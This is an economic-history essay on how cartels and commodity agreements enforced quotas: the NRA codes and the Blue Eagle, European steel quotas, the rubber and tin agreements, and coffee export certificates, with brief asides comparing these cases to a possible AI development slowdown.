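Taylor and Klein express a firm's decision in terms that fit the four-firm market described earlier. As before, C is the profit from complying and D the profit from cheating while the others comply. Let γ be the extra cost of obeying the code, mainly higher wages. Let B be the business that the firm expects to lose along with its Blue Eagle and F the cost of a fine or prison sentence, and let p and r be the firm's estimates of the chances that it will suffer each. In a single period, it complies if

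pB + rF ≥ (D − C) + γ.

In the four-firm market, D − C is 225. Suppose that γ is 25, that the firm would lose 500 in sales without the emblem, and that it ignores the remote chance of a fine. It will comply if it thinks it has at least a 50 per cent chance of losing the emblem. If it lowers that estimate to 40 per cent, the expected loss drops to 200 and it will cheat, even though the law, the penalty and the market are unchanged.

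Taylor and Klein argue that a change of this kind caused the crisis. Firms initially overestimated the risk of punishment. Those with the lowest estimates cheated first, and when nothing happened to them, their competitors lowered their own estimates and followed. David Mason, who ran the lumber industry's code authority, recalled that the code worked for many months because firms feared the consequences of breaking it, but that a few violators then went unpunished, became "more brazen and outspoken", and encouraged their neighbors to join them. By June 1934 the lumber code had almost no effect.

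The signs of weak enforcement were public. In December 1933 the entire compliance board of Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned because Washington had not acted on the cases the board had forwarded. The board estimated that only 30 per cent of the city's firms obeyed their codes, though nearly all displayed the Blue Eagle. The board in Lowell, Massachusetts, resigned a few days later for similar reasons. Consumers could no longer assume that a firm displaying the emblem followed the rules, so they had less reason to look for it.

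Taylor and Klein measured how much firms valued the emblem by counting how many of 200 newspaper advertisements carried it each week, using 25 from each of eight papers. The share peaked at 44 per cent in the autumn of 1933, fell to about 22 per cent by January 1934, and was around 5 per cent a year later. Complaints about violations of the codes' trade rules rose as the emblem disappeared, and peaked in April and May 1934.

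The NRA responded by trying to appear stricter than it was. Its chief lawyer, Blackwell Smith, proposed what he called a "Machiavellian" strategy of threats and well-publicized cases. On 1 March 1934, the agency called for 12 large firms to lose their Blue Eagle emblems, a day after the wife of Pennsylvania's governor complained that Blue Eagles were "adorning sweat shops". It also chose its courts carefully, because 80 per cent of Democratic district judges ruled in its favor on constitutional questions, while 71 per cent of Republican ones ruled against it.

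Despite a few prominent cases, the government rarely prosecuted. Over the life of the act, the NRA's field offices processed 155,102 complaints. They found 88,872 valid but settled them locally by explanation and threats. They sent 7,136 to Washington, where 2,064 went on to the Litigation Division. Only 564 reached a court, about one in 275 complaints.

### Which codes changed behavior

The same study tested the emblem's importance using monthly output figures for 66 industries from 1927 to 1937. Because the industries adopted their codes at different dates between July 1933 and March 1935, Taylor and Klein could compare growth before and after adoption, while allowing for the money supply, government spending and spare capacity. On average, output grew about 0.6 percentage points a month more slowly while a code was in force. The estimates that include the emblem imply a much larger effect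 at first. A code reduced growth by nearly four percentage points a month when the Blue Eagle appeared in 40 per cent of advertisements, but no longer reduced it when that share fell below about 11 per cent. This fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that firms may instead have dropped the emblem because their cartels were already failing.

*Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance* (Taylor 2007) uses a panel of the same size to examine which provisions mattered. Output fell most in industries whose codes limited new capacity, set production quotas or required firms to file data with a central board. More complex codes also worked better than simple ones. The data requirements helped only until the wave of cheating in spring 1934, because although they could reveal a violation to other firms, by then firms doubted that anyone would act on it. *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance*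 (Schuldt and Taylor 2018) finds that collusion was more successful in industries that already had a trade association, which may have helped firms write workable rules and monitor one another.

Economists have disagreed more about profits. In concentrated industries, a few large firms may be able to collude without a code, so profit margins should be higher above some critical level of concentration. Using census data on manufacturing, Alexander (1994), in *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation*, put this level at 60 per cent in 1933, found none in 1935, and found it again at 38 per cent in 1937. One reading is that the codes allowed even fragmented industries to collude for a time, and that some of them continued afterwards. However, Krepps (1997), in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act*, could not reproduce the shift when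 he used the same industries in every year. He also found that codes had no overall effect on margins and suggested that many of their rules were unenforceable. Taylor and Klein note that margins in his results did rise more in industries whose codes required open price filing, which was relatively easy to enforce.

In later work, Alexander argued that codes failed where firms' costs differed widely. The four-firm market helps explain why. Suppose one firm's costs are 10 per unit and the others' are still 20. With equal quotas of 10 units, the low-cost firm earns 500. If all four compete, it sells 24 units at a price of 34 and earns 576. It would therefore prefer competition, so the threat of returning to it cannot deter the firm from cheating. The firm would keep to a larger quota, but its rivals would have to accept smaller ones. Small, high-cost firms often had enough influence to write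 the codes in their own favor, and they did so because they mistakenly believed the NRA would make their larger competitors comply.

Alexander's main example was the macaroni industry. The head of its code, G.G. Hoskins, spent 1934 asking officials to prosecute large manufacturers he accused of breaking the code's price rules, while different departments of the NRA disagreed about whether the rules were legal. By January 1935, he wrote, members had concluded that all his assurances about enforcement "have been false". Alexander also compared many industries, using changes in plant size between 1929 and 1933 as a stand-in for differences in cost. Profits improved less where cost differences appeared larger, although she called the test "very rough".

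Records from individual plants suggest that the macaroni code had some effect all the same. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, found that margins did not change, but that prices became more alike across plants, changed less often, and responded less to costs, which are all common signs of collusion. Perhaps manufacturers followed a common price but higher wages absorbed the gain, or low-cost plants undercut that price often enough to keep margins down.

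The evidence is clearer for cement. Cement is heavy and expensive to transport, so a plant's main competitor is usually its nearest neighbor. Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, found that before the codes a plant charged more when its neighbor's costs were higher, as expected if the two were competing. Under the codes this relationship disappeared.

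By the time the Supreme Court struck down the act, many codes had been ineffective for a year. A jury had convicted the Schechter brothers, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, of violating New York's live poultry code. On 27 May 1935 the Court ruled unanimously in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* that Congress had given the president almost unlimited power to make codes and that the brothers' sales were too local for federal regulation. The act would have expired less than three weeks later, but many businessmen had expected Congress to renew it.

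### European steel quotas, 1980 to 1988

European steel companies had built plants for a boom that ended in 1974. From 1977 the Community's industry commissioner, Étienne Davignon, persuaded them to accept voluntary limits on deliveries. These limits collapsed when demand fell again in 1980, partly because Klöckner-Werke, a large West German producer, wanted a bigger share.

Article 58 of the Coal and Steel Treaty of 1951 already allowed the Community's executive, the Commission, to set compulsory production quotas if falling demand led to a "manifest crisis" and the member governments agreed. The Commission first used this power for steel in October 1980, in Decision 2794/80.

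The Commission calculated a reference output for each company from its production between July 1977 and June 1980. Every quarter it announced a percentage cut for crude steel and for each of four groups of rolled products. A company's quota was then

q = R(1 − a),

where R is its reference output for the quarter and a is the cut. With a reference output of 200,000 tonnes and a cut of 20 per cent, a company could produce 160,000 tonnes. From mid-1981 the Commission also limited how much of this the company could sell inside the Community.

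Companies had to report their production, and Commission inspectors could enter steelworks and examine the accounts. The standard fine was 75 European currency units, the Community's unit of account, per tonne above quota. The Commission could double it for repeat offenders and for companies that exceeded their quotas by 10 per cent or more. The treaty allowed fines up to the full value of the excess steel.

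Quotas based on past output favored companies whose plants had been busy in the reference years. Klöckner had invested heavily in a modern works at Bremen and argued that it could not cover its costs at the production level the Commission allowed. The Commission fined Klöckner for exceeding its quotas, and the company challenged both the quotas and the fines at the European Court of Justice. The Court upheld the system in rulings in 1982 and 1983, holding that the Commission did not have to guarantee every company enough production to be profitable, since the system's purpose was to share the burden of the crisis.

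The original decision was due to expire on 30 June 1981, but the Commission renewed the quotas that month and again in 1982, 1983, 1984, 1985 and January 1988. A quota can support prices while demand is weak, but it does not remove surplus capacity. Companies had little reason to close a mill if its past output entitled them to a share of the market.

State subsidies added to this problem. Governments covered the losses of steelmakers that would otherwise have shrunk or failed, so efficient companies had to hold back production to make room for subsidized competitors. In 1981 the Commission adopted rules that allowed aid only as part of a plan to reduce capacity and required it to stop by the end of 1985. It later extended the quotas to the same date. Companies closed a lot of capacity, but enough surplus remained that the Commission kept quotas on many products after the deadline.

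The quotas also needed protection from imports, as the Texas limits had by the late 1950s. From 1978 the Community negotiated limits on steel imports with the main exporting countries. In 1982 it had to accept restrictions on its own exports to the United States, where steelmakers had complained of subsidized European competition. Companies could then send less of their surplus abroad, which made the home market harder to balance.

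In 1987 the Commission offered to keep the quotas longer if companies committed to enough further closures. The companies did not offer enough, demand was recovering, and the last quotas expired on 30 June 1988.

### Why the steel quotas held better

The steel system covered at most a few hundred companies, and a small number of large groups produced most of the tonnage. Commission inspectors mainly had to compare tonnes produced with tonnes allowed. In the United States, 148,813 firms in New York City alone had signed the blanket code by 11 August 1933. The NRA's 1,400 compliance staff could visit only a fraction of the firms they were supposed to police, and they had to check wages, hours, prices and labels as well as production.

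The number of firms was less of an obstacle to enforcement within a single industry. Cement and macaroni producers were few enough that the NRA could have prosecuted the main offenders if it had wanted to. American officials did enforce quotas in another part of the New Deal, the legal sugar cartel, which lasted from 1934 to 1974 and set sales quotas for domestic and imported sugar. *The Economic Performance of Cartels* (Schmitz, Qi and Bridgman, 2009) attributes its members' widespread compliance to the government's enforcement powers.

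The steel fines were more credible than the NRA's penalties because the Commission could impose them itself. To avoid paying, a company had to go to court and prove the Commission wrong. The NRA, by contrast, had to persuade another agency to prosecute and then win before a judge who might reject the entire act. The steel fines also increased with the size of the violation. In the four-firm market, a firm's first unit above quota adds just under 30 to its profit, and each further unit adds less. A fine of 30 per unit therefore removes any reason to exceed the quota if the firm is sure to be caught. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the fine must be 60, which is the full price of the product and roughly the maximum that the treaty allowed. A flat fine of 200 would deter small violations but not one of 15 units, which would gain the firm 225.

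Even so, fines did not stop Klöckner from exceeding its quotas for several quarters. It had a modern plant and expected to do better than its rivals under open competition, much like the low-cost firms that broke the American codes. But other steelmakers saw the Commission fine it and the Court reject its arguments, so its example gave them little reason to think they could cheat safely. In Lincoln, by contrast, competitors could see that a firm that broke its code in 1933 still had its Blue Eagle in the window.

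## Rubber and tin: agreements undermined by producers outside them

Texas and the European Community could protect their quotas with import limits because their producers sold mainly at home. Rubber and tin sold worldwide, so producers outside an agreement could reach the same customers as its members. In 1922 Britain began restricting rubber exports from its colonies without the Dutch, who governed the other main growing region. From 1956 most tin-exporting countries limited their sales under treaties that Brazil, later the cheapest producer, never joined. Both arrangements raised prices for a time, but outsiders took much of the market that the members gave up.

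### The Stevenson scheme

The First World War kept Malayan rubber from reaching buyers, and an American slump in 1920 then cut demand. By 1922 growers were producing about 400,000 tons a year for a market that used 300,000, and surplus stocks were 110,000 tons. Rubber was selling below cost, and American investors were ready to buy plantations from bankrupt owners. The British government had at first refused to intervene, but the Colonial Office now asked a committee under Lord Stevenson to find a way to restrict output.

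The committee concluded that spring that restriction could not succeed unless the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, took part. The Dutch government refused, but British-owned estates that produced 25 to 30 per cent of the colony's rubber offered to limit their exports if Malaya and Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, made limits compulsory. As conditions worsened, Stevenson recommended taking the risk of restricting exports without the Dutch government. Leo Amery, a later Colonial Secretary, described the result as "a 75 per cent. control and with 25 per cent. leakage" (Hansard, 1928).

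*A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, an official report to the governments of the British Empire, explains the scheme's rules. Committees in the colonies estimated each estate's productive capacity, called its standard production. From 1 November 1922 an estate could export 60 per cent of this at a low rate of duty. If it exported more, the duty on all its exports rose to a prohibitive level. The percentage changed each quarter according to the average London price in the previous quarter. The scheme aimed at a price of 15 pence (1s. 3d.) a pound.

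| Average price in the quarter | Permitted exports in the next quarter |
|---|---|
| 18 pence or more | Up 10 percentage points |
| 15 to 18 pence | Up 5 points |
| 12 to 15 pence | Down 5 points, but not below 60 per cent |
| Below 12 pence | 55 per cent, then down 5 points a quarter until the price passed 15 pence |

The price averaged just under 15 pence in the first year but fell below 12 pence in 1924. By the end of that year, estates could export only 50 per cent of their standard production. Then manufacturers introduced a low-pressure tyre that needed about two pounds more rubber than the old kind. The price rose from 18 pence in January 1925 to 56 pence in June, and was 56 pence again in December.

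The rule could raise the export quota by at most 10 percentage points a quarter, so moving from 50 per cent to 100 took at least five quarters. Estates could not export their full standard production until February 1926, and by June the price had dropped to 21 pence. A cartel can survive a boom by raising its quotas, as Rotemberg and Saloner argued, but the Stevenson rule raised them so slowly that the extra rubber arrived as the boom was ending.

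The *Survey* puts part of the blame on American manufacturers. They had once paid 30 pence or more on long contracts, but after the scheme began they bought only for immediate needs, even when rubber cost 12 pence. This lowered the price, the low price reduced the next quarter's exports, and manufacturers were left with little stock when demand recovered. A report written for the imperial governments was likely to blame foreign buyers, but the mechanism it describes follows directly from the rule.

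The price spike also gave Americans a reason to use less plantation rubber. The historian Wueschner describes how Herbert Hoover worked for the scheme's repeal and encouraged new sources of rubber under American control. Tyre makers redesigned the low-pressure tyre to use no more crude rubber than older tyres, and they used rubber reclaimed from worn-out goods in cheap tyres. American consumption fell by about 25,000 tons in 1926, although the industry had expected it to rise by that much.

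Growers' supporters in Parliament thought critics exaggerated the threat from reclaimed rubber. Sir Frank Nelson, a former director of a rubber company, estimated that about 15 per cent of it competed directly with crude rubber. The cheap tyres wore out early, which increased demand for replacements in 1928 and 1929. Reclaimed rubber therefore seems to have hurt the growers less, and for a shorter time, than rising Dutch output did.

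### How Britain lost its share

The export figures for 1921 to 1924 come from what ministers told Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *Rubber exports*. The British share for 1926 comes from another answer in Hansard (1926), and the share for 1927 comes from the output totals in Hansard (1928).

| Year | British share of world output | Exports from Malaya (tons) | Exports from the Dutch East Indies (tons) |
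|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 69% | 151,000 | 71,000 |
| 1922 | 74% | 215,000 | 95,000 |
| 1923 | 62% | 195,000 | 123,000 |
| 1924 | 59% | 180,000 | 152,000 |
| 1926 | 60–65% | – | – |
| 1927 | 57% | – | – |

Nelson gave a higher figure for 1927, 63 per cent, perhaps because he counted British-owned estates on Dutch territory. By either figure, Britain had lost much of its lead in five years.

Between 1922 and 1924, exports from the British territories fell by 39,000 tons while those from the Dutch East Indies rose by 57,000, more than replacing the rubber Britain had withdrawn. Frank and Musacchio note in *The International Natural Rubber Market, 1870-1930* that rubber trees need six to eight years to yield well. The additional rubber must therefore have come from trees already in the ground. Native farmers in the Dutch colony, who had no part in the voluntary limits, raised their output from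 about 20,000 tons in 1922 to 80,000 in 1926.

A little algebra shows why restriction can pay at first and fail later. Let s be the members' share of world output. Suppose that when the price rises by 1 per cent, world purchases fall by ε per cent and outsiders' output rises by η per cent. To raise the price by 1 per cent, the members must cut their own sales by

c = [ε + (1 − s)η]/s per cent.

Restriction raises the members' revenue only if c is less than 1. Suppose s is 0.74, as in 1922, and buyers and outsiders can adjust only slightly at first, so ε is 0.2 and η is 0.1. Then c is about 0.3, and restriction pays well. If the members' share later falls to 0.6 while ε rises to 0.4 and η to 1, then c is 1.33, and any further price rise reduces their revenue. These values of ε and η are only illustrative, but the rubber market moved in this direction as tyre makers economised and Dutch growers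 expanded.

Rubber also leaked out of the restricted colonies themselves. Critics complained that smugglers were poorly policed and that officials had failed to cancel unused export coupons. Amery's estimate of 1927 output included some allowance for smuggled rubber, so the Colonial Office accepted that there was enough to affect its statistics.

The scheme had helped the British companies it was meant to save. According to Nelson, 21 per cent of them paid dividends in 1922 and 95 per cent in 1927. In May 1927 Amery still saw no reason to expect Dutch expansion to harm British interests in the long term. But the government changed its mind, and in April 1928 the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, announced that all restrictions would end on 1 November.

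Growers and manufacturers had jointly asked for three years to run down their stocks, but they got seven months. According to another MP, Sir Robert Hutchison, companies told their estates to produce as much as possible and store whatever they could not yet export. By fixing the end date in advance, the government had encouraged growers to build up a surplus to release on that date. The London price fell to about 8½ pence a pound in November, below the 10 pence that estates had expected production to cost when the scheme began.

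### Bringing in the Dutch

High prices in 1925 had also led native growers in the Dutch East Indies to plant heavily until 1927. Most of those trees became productive between 1931 and 1935, when the Depression had already reduced demand. Growers had already paid to clear and plant the land, and they could not recover that money by leaving the trees untapped. Trade figures compiled by the Economic History of Malaya project imply that the average value of a ton of Malayan rubber fell by more than 60 per cent between 1930 and 1932, while the quantity exported fell by only 8 per cent.

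Dutch estates now needed relief as well, and in 1934 the Netherlands joined Britain, India, France and Siam in an International Rubber Regulation Agreement that covered more than 90 per cent of world production. Each territory had a basic quota, and an international committee decided what percentage of it the territory could export. The agreement also restricted new planting, which the Stevenson scheme could not do on Dutch land. Within the member territories, a high price could no longer lead to many new growers several years later.

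Smallholders were the hardest producers to restrain. Many thousands of families grew rubber alongside food crops. Even in Malaya, the centre of the plantation industry, smallholders had 48 per cent of the rubber land in the state of Perak by 1921, according to the same project's *About rubber*. In the 1928 debate, an MP who had lived in the Dutch East Indies for 21 years predicted that the Dutch would never limit native production, because they had helped to build it up.

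The Dutch limited native rubber exports, at first by taxing them instead of giving each farmer a quota. Officials raised a special export duty until native exports fell to the permitted amount. If rubber fetched 100 abroad and the duty was 60, a dealer could pay the farmer no more than 40, less transport, and many farmers would stop tapping. Estates had individual quotas and kept the higher price on what they sold. From 1937 the Dutch gave native growers individual quotas too. In Malaya, officials assessed smallholdings much as they assessed estates. The economist Peter Bauer, who studied the system in the 1940s, concluded that the officials underestimated what smallholders' trees could produce and so shifted part of the estates' share of the cuts onto smallholders.

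Malaya as a whole gained from the restriction. Exports fell by a quarter between 1934 and 1936, from 465,000 tons to 350,000, but still earned about 209 million Malayan dollars because the average value of a ton rose by a third. The price remained unstable, rising by another 23 per cent in 1937 and falling by 26 per cent in 1938. The agreement lasted until early 1942, when Japan was conquering the main growing areas.

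### The tin agreements

Tin producers had their own cartel in the 1930s. After the war they invited the countries that bought tin to join them, and the first of six International Tin Agreements took effect in 1956. Rogers (1990), in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, estimates that the first members mined about 90 per cent of the world's tin but used only about half of it. The International Tin Council in London ran the agreements, with 1,000 votes for producers and 1,000 for consumers.

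The Council could restrict its members' exports. It also had a buffer stock, a fund that buys a commodity when the price is low and sells it when the price is high. John Maynard Keynes had preferred buffer stocks to the production limits of the 1930s, which he thought reduced world trade, according to The Spectator (1968). A fund that buys as much in bad years as it sells in good ones can steady the price without limiting output over the long run.

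*Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory 1990) sets out the rules of the first tin agreement, which had a floor price of £640 a ton and a ceiling of £880. The buffer stock manager could buy tin when the price was in the lowest third of the range, between £640 and £720, and had to buy at the floor. He could sell in the highest third, above £800, and had to sell at the ceiling. In between, he normally did not trade. Producing countries supplied him with tin and cash equivalent to 25,000 tonnes. The United States held a strategic stockpile of 350,000 tonnes, enough to supply the world for two years.

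Producers often relied on export controls instead of enlarging the fund. The controls kept tin off the market that the manager would otherwise have bought, so he had less to sell when the price rose. Partly for this reason, the market price broke through the ceiling more often than it fell below the floor. It spent 79 months outside the Council's range during the first 23 years. The economists Smith and Schink, in a 1976 study cited by Mallory, attributed what stability there was more to American stockpile sales than to the Council.

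### The cost of holding up the price

A buffer stock can recover if its manager underestimates a long rise in price. The manager sells all his tin, usually at a profit, and the price passes the ceiling. Rogers explains that underestimating a long fall is much more dangerous, because the manager ends up with no cash and a large stock of tin that is losing value.

Suppose that at a floor price of £8,000 a tonne, mines produce 15,000 tonnes a year more than users want. The fund must spend £120 million a year to keep this surplus off the market. After four years it owns 60,000 tonnes, bought for £480 million. At 10 per cent interest, financing that stock costs £48 million a year, on top of any new purchases. If the price then falls to £5,000, the stock is worth £300 million and the fund has lost £180 million plus the interest. Selling the stock quickly would lower the price further and increase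 the loss, since 60,000 tonnes was about a third of world consumption in 1980.

From 1965 the Council could also borrow against its tin. By the 1980s banks would lend 70 to 75 per cent of the metal's value, and the manager could use each loan to buy more tin, pledge that tin for another loan, and repeat the process. If the fund starts with enough money for Q tonnes and banks lend a fraction b of their value, it can eventually hold

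Q + bQ + b²Q + … = Q/(1 − b) tonnes.

If the fund can borrow three quarters of the value of its tin (b = 0.75), money for 10,000 tonnes buys 40,000. But a 25 per cent fall in the price then leaves its tin worth no more than its debt. Even a 10 per cent fall causes trouble, because a bank that has lent £75 million against tin worth £100 million will want £7.5 million back or another £10 million of tin. Lenders to the Council were especially exposed because the Council's own buying was holding up the price of the tin that secured their loans.

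### Brazil, smugglers and a falling market

Bolivia, which had some of the world's most expensive mines, and the United States refused to join the sixth agreement, which came into force in 1982. World tin production had exceeded consumption since 1978, and a deep recession was making the surplus worse. The Council had nevertheless raised its price range in late 1981. It bought 51,665 tonnes in 1982 and imposed strict export controls, which reduced members' exports by almost 40 per cent for three years.

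Brazil, which these controls did not bind, increased its exports by more than half in 1984, to 14,278 tonnes, or over 10 per cent of the world total. Smugglers in Southeast Asia sold about the same amount, most of it presumably from mines in countries that were supposed to be limiting exports. Consuming countries let this tin in, whereas importing countries kept out coffee from outside the coffee agreement. Malaysia pressed Brazil to limit its exports, but the Brazilian government did not want foreign rules to hold back a young industry with the lowest costs in the world.

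Manufacturers were also finding ways to use less tin. They replaced many tinplate drinks cans with aluminium ones and put a thinner coating of tin on the tinplate they still used. Tinplate accounted for 39 per cent of the tin used in six large industrial countries in 1976 and 28 per cent in 1986. World tin consumption was about 175,000 tonnes in 1980, almost the same as in 1929, despite decades of industrial growth. Price was only one cause of the stagnation, and Rogers found little sign that the much lower prices after 1985 won back customers. A can maker that has bought machinery for aluminium is unlikely to return to tinplate just because tin becomes cheaper.

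### October 1985

The US dollar's rise against the pound kept the Council solvent for a while. The Council set its price range in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the dollar, but it borrowed mainly in pounds. In pounds, the floor price rose from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985. Each new purchase cost more, but the tin it already held also gained value in pounds, so banks would lend more against it.

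The sixth agreement limited the buffer stock to 62,823 tonnes. To keep more tin off the market, the manager arranged "special borrows", in which a metal dealer bought tin and promised to sell it to the Council later. The dealer owned the tin until then, so it did not count towards the limit or appear in the Council's published holdings. Even member governments received only edited reports, months late, and some may not have understood how much the Council owed.

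When the pound recovered in April and May 1985, the value of the Council's tin fell. Banks asked for more security, and the manager could not provide it all. Canada wanted to lower the floor, but Malaysia opposed any reduction and had enough votes to block one. The Council had already compromised by allowing the manager to trade below the floor without changing it. In September tin-producing countries agreed to plan a contribution of £60 million, but no money arrived in time. On 24 October the manager told the London Metal Exchange that he had run out of funds, and the exchange suspended trading in tin.

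The Council owed banks and brokers about £900 million. Its net loss was smaller, because it still owned tin that creditors could sell, but that tin lost value as the price fell from above £8,000 a tonne to £6,000 within weeks and later below £4,000. The 22 member governments denied liability for the Council's debts, and the English courts agreed. The creditors settled in December 1989 for a fraction of their claims.

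Many creditors had assumed that governments would pay, although officials had given the metal exchange reasons to doubt it. At a meeting in February 1984, a Bank of England official warned the exchange's representatives not to assume that any government would step in if the fund ran out of money. In June 1985, the Department of Trade and Industry told the exchange that a British guarantee was unlikely. A few brokers stopped dealing with the Council, but most continued.

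### Why the tin agreement collapsed

*The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) attributes the failure to a price that was too high and control over too little of world production. Officials at UNCTAD, the United Nations trade agency, and delegates from developing countries thought the Council had simply lacked money. According to the news bulletin SUNS (1987), they argued that the agreement could not have collapsed if a proposed common fund for commodities had supported it.

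More money would certainly have prevented a default that October, but it would have removed the surplus only if demand had recovered at the supported price or producers outside the agreement had stopped expanding. Consumption exceeded production by about 45,000 tonnes in total from 1986 to 1988, but only after the price had halved and many high-cost mines had closed. At the old price, a fund with more money would probably have kept buying tin.

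Anderson and Gilbert's 1988 article *Commodity Agreements and Commodity Markets* focused on the manager's trading and the exchange rate. As Rogers summarises their argument, export controls were supposed to balance new supply with demand, while the buffer stock kept past surpluses off the market. Anderson and Gilbert suggested that the price floor might have held if the dollar had kept rising against the pound.

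The Council's purchases partly support their account. It bought only 2,415 tonnes in 1983 and 6,727 in 1984, far less than in 1982, so by then its main difficulty was paying for the tin it already had. The account explains well why the Council failed in 1985, after the pound recovered, and why it owed so much. Rogers adds that a less resourceful manager would probably have failed sooner, with smaller debts.

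However, the Council could buy so little after 1982 only because its members had cut their exports by almost 40 per cent. Brazil and the smugglers were filling the gap, and a stronger dollar would have given members more time but no way to stop them. The high price and incomplete membership are therefore the more basic causes, and Anderson and Gilbert's argument explains why they led to a sudden bankruptcy instead of a gradual retreat.

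### Prices that invite entry

Members of a cartel often choose a price that keeps their least efficient producers in business, and the higher they set it, the more an outsider gains from expanding. In the 1970s the most expensive tin mines had costs three times those of the cheapest, and export controls and high prices helped mines in Bolivia and elsewhere survive. The same prices gave Brazil's low-cost mines a very large profit. British rubber estates could produce at about 10 pence in 1922, so a target price of 15 pence was attractive to any Dutch or native grower with similar costs.

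How soon competition from outside producers arrives depends on how long they take to add capacity. Dutch growers could tap existing trees harder within months but needed at least six years to bring new ones into use. A similar delay would affect how long an AI slowdown could last if it did not bind all developers. The new capacity also remains after the price falls. Trees planted during the 1925 boom were still adding to the surplus in the 1930s, and Brazil's tin output rose from under 7,000 tonnes in 1979 to 44,000 in 1988, three years after the Council stopped supporting the price.

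The tin producers tried again in 1987 with export quotas of their own. This time Brazil agreed to observe them, although it did not join the producers' association, and prices recovered to a peak in 1989. The higher price encouraged more production, smugglers carried tin out of Brazil, and stocks grew from 33,200 tonnes to 43,200 in the quota period that ended in February 1990. Thoburn concludes in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* that sales from Brazil and China did much to make the new quotas ineffective.

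## Coffee, 1962 to 1989: quotas enforced by the buyers

Countries that used tin joined the tin agreements but still let in metal from Brazil and from smugglers. Coffee-importing countries took on a stricter duty under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 and its successors: their customs officers were supposed to turn away members' coffee that arrived without approved papers. The quotas operated from 1963 to 1973, from 1980 to 1986 and from 1987 to 1989. Coggins, in *Virtual decisions imperfect competition international coffee agreement*, ranks the coffee agreements well ahead of those for cocoa, sugar, natural rubber and tin, which had modest success at best.

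### Why the importers joined

A coffee tree takes three to five years to bear fruit and then produces for 25 to 40 more. Most of the cost is in clearing and planting the land, so growers pick the crop at almost any price. High prices after the Second World War led growers to plant heavily, especially in Africa, and the wholesale price then fell from about 79 cents a pound in 1954 to less than 35 cents in 1962.

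Producers first tried to limit exports by themselves. By 1960 their agreement covered 28 countries and about 90 per cent of world exports. Bilder, a lawyer on the American delegation of 1962, writes in his history *The International Coffee Agreement* that the producers set the quotas too high and that some members exceeded even those. Members also disagreed about which exports counted towards the quotas, and no importing country had agreed to help enforce them.

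The United States bought half of the world's coffee imports, but the Eisenhower administration had generally opposed commodity agreements. President Kennedy changed this policy in March 1961, in the speech announcing the Alliance for Progress, his aid program for Latin America. The Cuban revolution two years earlier had made U.S. officials anxious about poverty and unrest in the region, and each one-cent fall in the coffee price cost Latin America about $45 million a year. In August 1961, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon promised that the United States would help enforce export quotas with import controls.

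The political scientist Robert Bates doubts that Cold War fears are enough to explain American support for the agreement. He studied its origins and operation in *Open-Economy Politics* (1997) and summarises his conclusions in *Connotaciones sociales del mundo cafetero*. In his account, security counted for little in Congress, whose votes the agreement needed. Instead, State Department officials allied with the large coffee roasters and used American power for their own purposes at the consumer's expense.

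Roasters could support higher bean prices because a roaster whose rivals pay the same price can pass most of an increase on to coffee drinkers, who cut back only a little. *Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's Export Quota System*, a World Bank study (Akiyama and Varangis, 1989), estimated that a 10 per cent rise in the American retail price reduced imports by less than 5 per cent.

The Senate Finance Committee's *Coffee* (1965) gives some support to both explanations. The committee recommended a bill to authorize the border controls, citing the Alliance for Progress and the benefits of steadier prices, and noted that the American coffee industry was in favor. Five senators dissented, complaining that retail coffee had risen by 15 cents a pound in the 13 months since the United States joined the "coffee cartel", at a cost to consumers of $487 million a year. Their complaint overstated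 the agreement's effect, because frost and drought had ruined much of Brazil's crop in 1963.

Congress passed the bill later that year. The authority for border controls would end early if Congress found an unwarranted rise in the price. The United States also held 400 of the importers' 1,000 votes, enough to block any annual quota, and without a quota exporters could sell as much as they liked. These powers gave exporters a reason to keep prices moderate. In November 1963 a proposal to raise the quota by 2.25 per cent failed by 25 votes, but in February 1964 the members approved a 5 per cent increase. The dissenting senators thought exporters had given way only because Congress was threatening to withhold the controls.

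### Certificates and stamps

Every year the International Coffee Council, the members' governing body, estimated demand and set a total quota, which it divided among the exporting countries in fixed shares. An approved agency in each country issued a certificate of origin for every shipment. At first the certificates only identified where the coffee came from, so that the International Coffee Organization in London could compare each country's shipments with its quota.

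Later the Organization also supplied each country with stamps to match its quota. Under the International Coffee Organization's *Rules for the Application of a System of Certificates of Origin*, approved in 1978, a certificate was valid only if it carried stamps that added up to the net weight of the coffee. Once an exporting country had used its stamps, it could not legally ship more coffee to members until it received new ones. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 678/87* (1987) included rules for returning unused stamps.

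The system resembled the tenders required to ship oil out of Texas in 1934, except that foreign customs officers did the checking. If exporters had only watched one another, they could have inferred cheating only after the sale. With customs checks, an exporter of unstamped coffee was likely to lose the sale. In the four-firm example, a border check would reduce both the gain from cheating and the time it takes to detect it.

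Checking was also concentrated in a few places, because the United States and Europe together took about nine tenths of world imports. Their customs posts were a chokepoint, as a handful of chip suppliers might be for AI developers. Exporting governments needed foreign currency, so they had good reason to ignore a little extra coffee leaving their ports. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation (EEC)*, importers agreed to demand certificates even while quotas were suspended, which kept the trade records complete.

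Buyers could also discourage producers from staying outside the agreement. The 1962 agreement required importing members to limit their purchases from non-member producers to past levels until the membership covered 95 per cent of world exports, so a country that stayed out could not expand in the main markets the way Brazil's tin mines later did. By the 1980s the exporting members accounted for more than 95 per cent of the world's coffee exports.

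### Cheap coffee for non-members

The quotas did not apply everywhere. In 1962 several producers wanted to exempt "new markets" in Eastern Europe, Africa and Asia, where people drank little coffee. The United States objected that East Germany and Bulgaria had used a similar exemption under the earlier agreement to re-export coffee to the traditional markets, a leading way of evading that agreement. The conference allowed the exemption but prohibited re-export, and a country that broke the rule would lose its exempt status.

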